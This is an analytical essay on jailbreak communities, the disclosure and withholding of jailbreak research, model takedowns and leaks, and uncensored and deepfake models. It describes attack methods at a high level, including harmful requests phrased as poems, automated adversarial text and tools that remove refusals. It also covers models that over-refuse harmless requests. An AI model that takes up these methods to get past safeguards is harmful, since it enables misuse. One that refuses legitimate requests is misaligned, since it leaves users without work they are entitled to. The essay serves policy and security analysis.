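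PiunikaWeb reported within hours that former members were filling Discord groups and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no single operator. It gave no figures, and no one seems to have published a count of jailbreak activity before and after the ban. It is therefore unclear how many of the 229,000 members moved, gave up or had stopped visiting long before.

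Earlier research found that when Reddit acted against r/The_Donald and r/Incels, the independent sites their members moved to had fewer active users and newcomers. Jailbreakers could move more easily because Discord already had active groups. *PrompTrend* reported in July 2025, five months before the ban, that 42.9% of the jailbreaks in its data first appeared on Discord. The ban probably affected casual visitors more than the most committed jailbreakers, who had probably joined Discord already. Casual visitors could find a Reddit page through a search engine but need an invitation link for a Discord group. The ban may also have reduced the supply of new prompts somewhat, if occasional contributors were still as important as they had been in 2023.

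The ban also angered some people. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece, calls it a power move against users who already lacked control over tools they were paying for. It criticizes AI companies for tightening restrictions after promising more freedom, including adult modes. This is a clearer expression of reactance than anything Inie and colleagues reported, but it comes from one blogger and doesn't show that anger about the ban led anyone to write more jailbreaks. The piece also claims that jailbreaking simply moved elsewhere, but offers no measurements.

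Other platforms were becoming stricter at about the same time. X, formerly Twitter, banned jailbreaking and related techniques for overriding safety controls in terms that took effect on 15 January 2026. Users who break this rule can lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb also mentions that GitHub was removing collections of prompts, and suggests that the platforms were coordinating, but similar decisions within a few weeks are weak evidence of this. The British piracy studies suggest that simultaneous closures work better than isolated ones, but Discord remained open to jailbreakers.

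### Patching and banning compared

After a forum ban, a jailbreak still works for anyone who has already copied it. Patching the model makes the prompt useless on that model, even if it stays online, so people have little reason to pass it on. This may be why the basic DAN disappeared without anyone having to remove it.

After a patch, people looking for a forbidden answer still want it, and those who enjoy the challenge have a new one. Inie and colleagues' interviewees were confident that people would always find another way in. Each patch can therefore stop one method from spreading while starting a search for the next. More jailbreaks in circulation may even be a sign that the patches are working, because users whose prompts keep failing have to write new ones.

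A simple model with invented numbers helps to show how patches and forum closures interact. Suppose a community has one working jailbreak at a time. It works for *L* days before the developer patches it, and the community then needs *S* days to find another. The share of the time in which a working jailbreak exists is

share = *L* ÷ (*L* + *S*)

| Situation | *L* | *S* | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
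| Slow patches, open forum | 60 days | 5 days | 92% |
| Fast patches, open forum | 10 days | 5 days | 67% |
| Fast patches, closed forum | 10 days | 10 days | 50% |
| Closed forum, developer notices later | 20 days | 10 days | 67% |

Closing the forum makes it harder for people to combine their ideas, so in this example the search takes twice as long. But developers also read the forums, and Inie and colleagues found that many of the early methods stopped working partly because people had shared them openly. If the closure also doubles the time the developer takes to notice and patch a new jailbreak, the two effects cancel out. One family of prompts stayed on Discord for more than three months, which suggests that such delays are possible. *PrompTrend* warns that defenders who watch only formal repositories encounter attacks after communities have refined them. However, fewer people would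 know about a jailbreak in a private group, so a closure could reduce its use even if it survived for longer.

Real communities have many jailbreaks at once and can try them on several models. On FlowGPT in 2023, about 90% of jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5, but many also worked on other companies' models. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the best prompt for each of four other models succeeded 91% to 97% of the time. One of those models was Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's leaked LLaMA, and OpenAI's November update did not protect it.

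## Since 2023: publishing or withholding jailbreak methods

Academic and professional researchers also discover jailbreaks, and they have to decide how much to publish. Most want others to check their findings and developers to fix the flaw. Publishing the full method helps with both, but it also gives the attack to anyone who reads the paper.

A researcher can publish working prompts or code immediately, or tell the developers first, a software industry practice called responsible or limited disclosure. Some researchers publish their results without working examples, or show the details only to people they have vetted. They can also combine these approaches, for instance by warning developers, publishing the results and sharing the prompts only with auditors. A researcher who says nothing avoids spreading the method, but the developer may never hear of the flaw, and somebody else may find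 it and use it in secret.

### From open code to controlled access

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searched automatically for text that would jailbreak a model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that the text also worked on models that hadn't been used to find it. Zou's team told several large developers about the technique before publishing, then released the paper and the code. They argued that a determined group could have found the technique anyway.

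Open release also became common for jailbreak benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. JailbreakBench, for example, requires people who submit attacks to make them public. This lets anyone repeat a test, but a developer can then train a model on the published prompts and raise its score without making it safer against new prompts. Some benchmarks have tried to prevent this by controlling access to their prompts, as SORRY-Bench does, or by generating new ones, as JBDistill does.

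MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, withheld much more of its benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first directly and then using known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons published the categories of attack, the scoring rules and each model's overall grade. It withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks, and did not say which model was weakest on which subject. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions.

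Maple and colleagues treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. They were just as careful with child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to abuse, so MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can give reliable margins of error.

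This secrecy makes the benchmark harder to check. Maple and colleagues admit that their automated judges exceed their target error rate and tend to mark safe answers as unsafe. Outsiders with the full records might find other faults. Maple and colleagues mention only one outside review of the attack code, which was done by a member of MLCommons. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that make AI models, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so a review by someone with no stake in the results would be more convincing.

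### Evidence from software security

There is no good study of whether publishing a jailbreak leads more people to use it. The closest evidence concerns flaws in ordinary software, where security companies can count attacks on their customers' computers.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. They searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files and checked when each file had first appeared. Between 2008 and 2011, attackers had used 18 flaws while they were still secret, for an average of 312 days. Before disclosure, attackers used 15 of these flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers each, but those targets had almost no defence. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

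The size of the increase is uncertain. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Some attacks might have spread without disclosure, and the growing number of attacks may have led to it.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. According to the researchers' summary for the LSE's business blog, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets. The effect was larger when security staff had many other new flaws to deal with. But the total number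 of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also led firms to protect themselves sooner, and do not conclude that limited disclosure is always better.

This is consistent with the huge increase in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found. They compared the periods before and after a flaw became public, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making it public. Disclosing a flaw publicly can greatly increase attacks, even if a few weeks' private warning makes little difference to the eventual total.

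Other evidence is more favourable to limited disclosure. Some security companies buy flaws from the people who find them, tell the software's maker and protect their own customers. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) compared 345 flaws disclosed this way with 12,904 others, using alerts from 2006 and 2007. Attackers were just as likely to exploit the purchased flaws eventually, but they took longer to start and caused fewer alerts. A later analysis by the same researchers also found a lower risk of exploitation. In both analyses, finders chose which flaws to sell, so the purchased ones may have been harder to exploit regardless of how they were disclosed.

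### How far the comparison holds

Jailbreaks of a hosted model resemble software flaws in that the company can patch them, and attackers may read about them before the patch is ready. Patches to a hosted model take effect sooner because users have nothing to install. Bilge and Dumitras note that computer owners often delay updates, partly because a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update systems. A private warning about a jailbreak should therefore be more useful than one about installed software, provided the developer acts on it.

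Suppose, with invented numbers, that a few insiders use a jailbreak 10 times a day, that publishing it would raise this to 1,000, and that the developer needs 30 days to fix it.

| What the researcher does | What the developer does | Uses before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | Starts work at once | 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 |
| Warns the developer and publishes after the fix | Starts work at once | 30 × 10 = 300 |
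| Warns the developer and publishes after 90 days | Does nothing until publication | 90 × 10 + 30 × 1,000 = 30,900 |

A private warning prevents 99% of the uses if the developer takes it seriously, and none if the developer ignores it. Researchers therefore often set a deadline for publication. Bilge and Dumitras report that software makers give priority to flaws that are already public or soon will be, which suggests that they respond to this pressure. A deadline also has risks. In 2011, attackers sent a file exploiting one flaw to 15 organisations in the two weeks before its disclosure, apparently to use it as much as they could.

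The table applies only when a fix works. A software patch can remove a programming error, but a jailbreak often exploits a general weakness in how a model responds to language. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard against known jailbreaks, for example, failed against many reworded versions of them. One method may also work on models from many companies, so the researcher has to warn all of them and cannot wait indefinitely for the slowest.

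The comparison is weakest for open-weight models. Maple and colleagues single them out because nobody can patch them centrally, so 90 days' warning delays misuse of an existing version by at most 90 days. But a new jailbreak also adds less to what someone with the weights can already do, because they can often use an uncensored version.

Publication can also help developers train the next generation of open-weight models to resist known attacks. In the MLCommons tests, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to direct requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, although the models may also have misunderstood the altered prompts. For the three smaller models, jailbreak prompts raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average. Publishing an attack may therefore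 do the most lasting damage to small open-weight models, which are also the ones most people can run at home.

### The withheld poems

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that chatbots were more likely to answer harmful requests phrased as poems. Across 25 models from nine companies, 20 handwritten poems succeeded in 62% of attempts on average. Poems that a program made from 1,200 standard harmful requests succeeded about 43% of the time. The researchers withheld the working poems and printed a harmless one about baking a cake to show what the others looked like.

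These success rates may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers counted any willing response to a harmful request as unsafe, even if it gave little useful information. Their paper also gives two figures for how much verse increased the success rate of the standard requests, up to 18 times in one place and up to three times in another. Outsiders could check such claims more easily if they had the prompts.

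Withholding the poems hid their wording, but the method is in the paper's title. The researchers told WIRED that the poems were too dangerous to share, and that writing them was "probably easier than one might think", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. If almost anyone can write such a poem, keeping 20 of them secret prevents very little misuse. It may prevent some, because the handwritten poems worked better than the automatic ones, even though the program that wrote the automatic ones had five handwritten poems to imitate. But the two sets also made different requests, so the 19-point gap between them doesn't reliably measure how much less effective an imitator's poems would be.

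This case is a rough test of the effect of curiosity, because people had little reason to feel reactance. If curiosity mattered, the secrecy should have attracted attention and led people to try writing their own poems.

Withholding the poems did attract some attention. Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails* mentioned that they were missing. Futurism covered the study in November and then published Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* the following month, so the secrecy produced at least one extra article. That article's headline resembles those about GPT-2 in 2019. Other coverage concentrated on the discovery itself, including DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) and an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content*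 (2025). Journalists would probably have been amused that poetry could get past a chatbot's guardrails even if the researchers had published every poem.

There is less evidence that people tried the method because of the secrecy. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025), a blog post about the study, dismissed the reasons for withholding the examples and wrote a satirical riddle in verse to try on chatbots. In December another group released a follow-up in Portuguese, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025). Other researchers took up the method after only about a month, without the original poems, but scientists often follow up surprising results whether or not anything was withheld.

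Nobody seems to have counted how many other people tried putting harmful requests in verse. AI companies could search their records for such requests from before and after the news coverage. That would measure the effect of the publicity as a whole. Isolating the effect of withholding the examples would require a similar study with published examples.

The researchers said that Anthropic was the only developer to have acknowledged them, according to *Poetic Prompts Jailbreak AI Models in 62% of Tests, Researchers Report*, an automated Particle.news summary and so a weak source. Other companies may have worked on the problem without replying. If they did no such work, they did not use the time gained by withholding the poems.

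### When enthusiasts already know the method

Some researchers argue that secrecy is pointless once a jailbreak is circulating. In November 2026, Ackles and Whitson published *Blind Compliance*, which reprinted much of a popular jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude models, with some of the harmful examples removed, and compared its wording with the tactics of abusive partners. They considered whether their paper might help the jailbreak spread, but concluded that it was more likely to help security researchers, because jailbreaks were already freely available in the communities that used them and few people outside had studied them. They also thought they could not make their argument without reproducing the text.

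Their first reason is fairly strong in this case. The jailbreak came from a public forum with about 37,000 visitors a week, and its maker recommended that version for models older than the latest Claude Opus. Anyone determined to find it could, and an academic paper was unlikely to attract many people who wanted to use it. Their second reason is less convincing. A close reading needs some quotations, but short extracts could have supported many of the same points.

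The argument fails if it depends on everything on the internet being equally available. A method can be common knowledge among 37,000 enthusiasts and still be unknown to almost all of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. The few who want to misuse one may never join a jailbreak forum or test a long list of prompts to find one that works. They can learn from a paper or news article which method works and on which models. Some jailbreaks stay in private groups for months, and publishing one of those would reveal much more than reprinting a popular forum post.

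The effect of publication also depends on how easy the method is to use. Knowing that a complicated attack exists does not help someone who lacks the skill or computing power to carry it out, so withholding the code can limit its use. A one-sentence description of the poetry jailbreak, however, gave away most of the method. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* told readers that anyone who could write a few stanzas could use it. For a method like this, whether to announce it before developers have had time to respond matters much more than whether to leave the examples out of the paper.

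### Bounties and safe harbours

Developers can also pay people to report jailbreaks privately, as software companies have done for years with security flaws. Bilge and Dumitras found that some programmes paid up to $10,000 for a working attack, while one software maker offered prizes of up to $60,000. Buyers on a secretive but legal market paid as much as $250,000, so bounties could not always compete on price. Ransbotham and colleagues doubted that payments would win over many malicious hackers, and expected them mainly to encourage well-meaning researchers to look harder. The delay in attacks on purchased flaws suggests that payments can still be worthwhile.

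In 2024, Anthropic offered invited testers a bounty of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made a protected version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people tried over two months, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a new version of the system to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a single general-purpose jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The two versions differed, so the public did not necessarily outperform the invited testers, but the second test shows that one bounty without a successful jailbreak does not prove that a system is secure.

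A bounty usually requires the finder to keep the method private, at least for a time. This may not appeal to hobbyists, who often publish jailbreaks for recognition. Maple and colleagues suggest recording when each researcher submits a finding, so researchers can get credit for discovering an attack without publishing it.

People who test a model without an invitation also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Such a promise could matter under rules like X's 2026 ban on jailbreaking, which makes no obvious distinction between researchers and people trying to cause harm. No studies appear to have examined whether safe harbours lead to more private reports or fewer public jailbreaks. A developer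 that offers a safe harbour can also still ignore the reports it receives.

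## Since 2024: language models withdrawn, gated or modified after release

Jailbreak researchers can decide what to withhold before they publish, but since 2024 some companies have tried to withdraw models that were already public. Others require people to register before downloading, and most train their models to refuse harmful requests.

### WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, which Microsoft claimed was one of the most powerful open language models. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a 16 April post reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise harmful output. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication, according to a news report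 quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

Several people who had already downloaded WizardLM-2 uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment and does not appear to have pursued the copies. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, continued to offer WizardLM-2 after the withdrawal, so its customers could use the model without finding a re-uploaded copy. OctoAI published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, but it was selling access to the model, so its tests were no substitute for an independent check.

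Even a complete withdrawal might not have prevented much harm. Microsoft's team had made WizardLM-2 by modifying Mixtral 8x22B, a Mistral model that anyone could download. Because the team had missed the test, nobody knew whether its version was more dangerous than the original. The withdrawal enforced Microsoft's own procedure, and Microsoft had not announced any particular danger.

The deletion made news, and some readers presumably heard of the model only for that reason. Without download figures for the copies, there is no way to tell how many of them used it. If Microsoft had left the model up, people could have downloaded it from an official page, and companies would have had fewer doubts about using it. The withdrawal therefore probably reduced the model's spread somewhat, though it came too late to stop it.

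### How many copies survive

Suppose that *n* public copies of a model exist, and that the publisher removes each one with probability *q*, whatever happens to the others. It removes all of them with probability *q*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is

P(survival) = 1 − *q*ⁿ

With 20 copies and a 90% chance of removing each, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On average, two copies survive.

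| Public copies | Publisher removes each with 90% probability | With 99% probability | With 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

With 20 copies, the publisher would need a more than 99.7% chance of removing each one to keep the chance that any copy survives below 5%.

In practice, removals are not independent. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* describes a system for handling copyright complaints that links copies to the page they came from, so that disabling the original disables them all. If 20 copies are linked and the complaint has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that any survive is 10%, compared with 88% if each removal were independent. GitHub then began to require copyright owners to name each copy, because some differ significantly from the original. If the 20 copies are spread across four sites,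 and each site has a 90% chance of removing all the copies it hosts, the chance that any survive is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The number of separate hosts can therefore matter more than the number of copies.

The formula also leaves out people who upload new copies from their own computers. When they do, the number of copies available depends on how quickly hosts find the new ones. If people upload five copies a week and each stays up for ten days, about seven are available at any time. If each stays up for only one day, the average falls to 0.7, and often none will be available.

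More seriously, the formula leaves out how easy a surviving copy is to find. Suppose 10,000 people look for a withdrawn model and one copy survives. Perhaps 8,000 of them will get it if it is the first search result, but perhaps only 100 if it is in a private chat group. The formula gives the same probability of survival in both cases, but the withdrawal has prevented 20% of the downloads in the first and 99% in the second. Some people may also avoid an unfamiliar copy because they fear someone has tampered with it.

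### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the copy next door

One of the models removed was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images. The New York company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Its developers trained it on images listed in LAION, a huge index of pictures and captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It also identified this lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

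LAION's makers took the index offline immediately, but the model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, days after David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why it was still available. Runway, however, called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

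By 7 September someone had uploaded a copy to the same site. In November 2025 Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for the copy, apparently for the previous month, and 476,000 for a related model that fills in missing parts of pictures. Automated and repeated downloads may account for much of this, but the model was still easy to obtain.

The copy was also easy to find. In *License Agreement Error*, a July 2025 thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who had reached the deleted page thought he had a licence problem and asked for access. The first person to reply told him that the page no longer existed and directed him to a copy with the same content.

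Runway doesn't seem to have asked Hugging Face to remove the copy. Whatever its aim, Runway stopped offering an embarrassing old model under its own name, but removing one page did very little to make abuse images harder to produce, which the Stanford researcher David Thiel had urged. Hugging Face had also been cautious about an earlier request to take the model down, when Stability AI claimed that Runway's release was a leak of Stability AI's property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the ownership as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew its complaint.

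### Mistral asks for credit

Mistral responded very differently when one of its models leaked in January 2024. A user posted the model, called Miqu, on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. People who tested it found it matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

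Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the model. He said that it was an old model Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and that the leaked version was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's source. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he left a comment on the model's Hugging Face page suggesting that the person who had posted it "might consider attribution". He didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model.

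The users who replied in *Might consider attribution* were mostly delighted. They praised Mistral, joked that they were taking part in history, and asked for the uncompressed weights, since the leaked version was less precise. One person was furious with the others for demanding more when Mistral had let the stolen model stay online. Mistral had avoided the outrage that Jansen and Martin blame for most backfires.

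Mistral lost little by leaving Miqu online, because it still had the uncompressed original and had moved on to better models. A company that had lost its best model might have tried harder to get it removed. Mistral's choice protected its reputation but didn't limit the spread, since the model remained as easy as possible to get. There seem to be no download counts available to show whether Miqu spread more or less than WizardLM-2.

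The case also suggests that a company's ban may not be the only reason people share leaked models. In another Hugging Face discussion, *Ethical issue(s)*, a user called keeping Miqu online "a digital middle finger" and wrote of open access to knowledge and the thrill of having something out of a cyberpunk novel. Mistral had not asked for the model to be removed, so the user may have been reacting to closed models in general, or simply enjoying the leak.

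### Claude Code and the limits of takedowns

Anthropic tried much harder to recover source code it had published by accident. On 31 March 2026 it released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a debugging file that led to the program's source code. The code ran to nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak exposed the software that gives Claude models their instructions and lets them work on a user's files, but not the weights of any model.

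People copied the code across GitHub within hours. A post on X that claimed to link to it received more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright complaint, and GitHub initially reported acting against a network of 8,100 pages. Anthropic then said the takedown had affected more pages than it intended. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reposts a report from PCMag, gives the reduced total as one page and 96 copies, or 1.2% of the original number. The 8,100 figure that many headlines repeated is therefore a poor measure of how far the leaked code had spread. Some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, also misreported it as 8,100 separate takedown requests.

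Before GitHub had processed the complaint, a programmer used AI to rewrite the code in another programming language. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) reports that 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked the new version in one day, and that it was still online and under active development in mid-April. Copyright takedowns work best against exact copies, and it was unclear whether the rewrite infringed Anthropic's copyright, partly because AI had reportedly written about 90% of the original.

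There is little sign that the takedowns caused the interest. The code belonged to a popular product, the leak was already news, and the rewrite appeared before the removals took effect. But the programmer may well have expected Anthropic to act, and more people learned of the rewrite from later reports about the takedowns.

The leaked code is only partly comparable to model weights. The leaked file was about 60 megabytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model usually takes up about 16 gigabytes, so the code was much easier to copy. Weights also can't be translated into another programming language to get round a complaint, but people can retrain a model and publish the result under a new name, and a host looking for exact copies will not recognise it.

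### Gates with open copies beside them

Meta uses a lighter restriction for many of its Llama models, which people can download from Hugging Face after registering and accepting a licence. The licence in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* requires users to be old enough to give legal consent and, if they accept it for an employer, to have the authority to bind that employer. *Instructions for downloading LLaMA LLM model*, a guide for one research project, tells users to open an account, confirm their email address, fill in the form and create an access token (a password for software). Approval typically takes less than 30 minutes.

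That is a small obstacle for most people, but Meta doesn't approve everyone. The discussion page for another Llama 3.1 model on Hugging Face includes complaints headed "Access denied in Canada" and "Llama 3.1 models continuously unavailable". It's unclear from the headings whether Meta had rejected these users because of where they lived or something else had gone wrong. But Meta's terms for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images, released in September 2024, grant no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Europeans may still use products that other companies build with the models.

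People who can't get Llama 3.1 through Meta's request form can often find a copy that doesn't require one. Meta's licence allows people to redistribute the model if they include the licence, and Nous Research has published a copy, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, with the licence and use policy attached. The terms still apply to anyone who downloads a copy, but Meta doesn't collect their details or decide whether to approve them. By allowing redistribution, Meta restricts access much less than it did with the first LLaMA in 2023.

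The available download counts are too patchy to measure how many people avoid the gate. A third-party page, *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, listed 5.4 million downloads for Meta's gated original in February 2026, citing Hugging Face's data. In March 2025, Hugging Face showed two downloads in a month for one small copy, whose publisher asked visitors to seek Meta's approval before using it. The dates differ, the first figure is second-hand, and the count for one obscure copy can't show how often people download popular ones. A proper comparison would set the original's downloads against the total for all copies on the same day.

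If the figure for the original is roughly right, the model was widely used despite the form. Meta probably loses some casual users, who give up on the form or choose a model without one. An ungated copy gives a company no extra rights, so regional exclusions are probably more effective against European companies than against European hobbyists.

### Counting uncensored models

People who have a model's weights can also remove the refusals that its developers trained into it. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, labels or descriptions suggested that someone had removed the refusals. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 pages from 1,303 accounts. About a tenth of the pages had no download figures, and the rest had 43.1 million downloads in total.

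His search could have missed models whose makers did not advertise what they had done. It could also have included models that still refused most harmful requests, because it looked for words such as "roleplay" as well as "uncensored". More than half the pages offered a format suited to home computers. Many of these pages repackaged models that had their own pages, so the number of distinct uncensored models was smaller than 8,608.

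To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five ordinary ones on 50 requests for harmful or legally restricted material. The modified models fully or partly complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were nonsense or errors. Larger models were not reliably more compliant than smaller ones, so someone with an ordinary gaming computer could run a model that rarely refused.

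Sokhansanj chose one model from each of several families, favouring large and recent ones, so the 20 models were not a random sample. GPT-5 labelled the answers, and its labels matched his on 99.7% of a sample of 300, but nobody else checked his labels. Some requests broke Chinese rules on political content, which people elsewhere might not consider unsafe. The gap between 80.0% and 19.2% is too large for these problems to explain. But it measures whether the models answered, and an answer to a dangerous question may be wrong or useless.

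The spread was substantial but not enormous by Hugging Face's standards. All the uncensored models together had only slightly more downloads than one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million. They made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site. Download counts probably capture a larger share of use for uncensored models than for ordinary ones, because few companies offer uncensored models online. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025.

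The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads of uncensored models, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. Many of these accounts appeared to belong to individuals or small groups. Jailbreaks in 2023 came from a much broader group. Closing the top 20 accounts would at first affect most downloads, but other people already have the files, and a large audience would look for new suppliers.

New uncensored models appeared faster after major releases such as Llama 2 in July 2023, and growth was strongest in the second half of 2024. It had slowed by the summer of 2025, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models to modify. Later figures suggest that it picked up again. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had modified with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say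 'no'*, an NPR report. This category is narrower than the one Sokhansanj used to count 8,608 models, so the lower figure does not show a decline. The number of model pages grew about tenfold, but Hugging Face was growing too, and NPR gives no matching download figures.

### Refusals, false alarms and cheaper tools

People may make uncensored models because they resent being refused. The clearest evidence comes from the developer of a program that automatically removes a model's refusals. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, creating "a stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent. His position is close to reactance, although he objects to who sets the rules as much as to any loss of freedom. Many people who don't share his views can also use his program.

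If resentment drove most of the activity, people should modify the strictest models most often. Sokhansanj's figures offer some support for this. Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, refused more of his requests than the other ordinary models, and their share of newly uncensored models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. But Qwen was also becoming much more popular, and Sokhansanj attributes the rise to this wider adoption, its ability in many languages and its good instructions for modifying it. To separate the effect of strictness from that of popularity, researchers would need to compare each family's share of uncensored models with its share of all modified models.

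Many users of uncensored models may want fewer false refusals. A model is less useful to people who mean no harm if it declines to discuss a fictional murder or explain a computer virus to a security analyst. NPR mentions complaints about refusals of harmless requests, and describes legitimate uses of uncensored models in security research and in police simulations of terrorist attacks. Sokhansanj's data also include role-playing models, which suggests that some of the demand is for fiction and sexual content. If people choose uncensored models mainly to avoid false refusals, better-targeted safeguards should make those models less appealing.

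That is hard to check for models that people run at home. NPR's evidence of use is anecdotal, and much of the use it describes is not innocent. Several people on X said they had made pornography, someone in a chat room supporting the Islamic State group claimed to have asked about explosives, and a user of a criminal forum wanted help with scam calls. Researchers who look for crime and extremism will find more cases like these than cases of novelists frustrated by refusals. One of the ordinary models Sokhansanj tested already complied with 39% of his requests, far more than the others, yet somebody had made an uncensored version of it, so at least some people want no refusals at all, or enjoy removing them.

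The fall in cost best fits the timing of the recent growth. In 2024, researchers removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, according to work that Sokhansanj cites. By 2026, the automatic program could sometimes remove safeguards in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security services, told NPR that a task once suited to a senior data scientist now required only internet access and a $400 laptop. Alice benefits when people worry about such tools, but its finding that the program became more popular from February matches the rise in the number of models.

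Faster tools can increase the number of uncensored models even if demand doesn't grow. When making one takes an afternoon instead of weeks, hobbyists will publish versions that hardly anyone wants. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed versions made up 47.5% of the pages but only 10.1% of the downloads, although he had to use unreliable labels to infer which versions were compressed. Downloads per model should have fallen since 2024 if faster tools are the main cause of the growth, and held steady or risen if demand has grown too.

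Restricting the uncensored models on a hosting site would matter less now than when they were difficult to make, because a user who can't find one may be able to make one from an ordinary open-weight model. The developer of the program that automates this told NPR that he was working to keep it available even if sites such as Hugging Face removed the models people had made with it.

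## 2025 and 2026: measured effects of bans by model hosts and of a deepfake site's closure

In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, deleted every model built to imitate a real person, and volunteers copied some of them to Hugging Face. A few weeks earlier MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people, had closed. Researchers had counted deepfake models before these events and have since measured some of what followed, so the evidence is better than it is for the language models that companies withdrew in 2023 and 2024.

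### Deepfake models before the bans

Most deepfake models are adapters, small files of extra weights that change what an existing image model produces, for example by teaching it one person's face. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had labelled "celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

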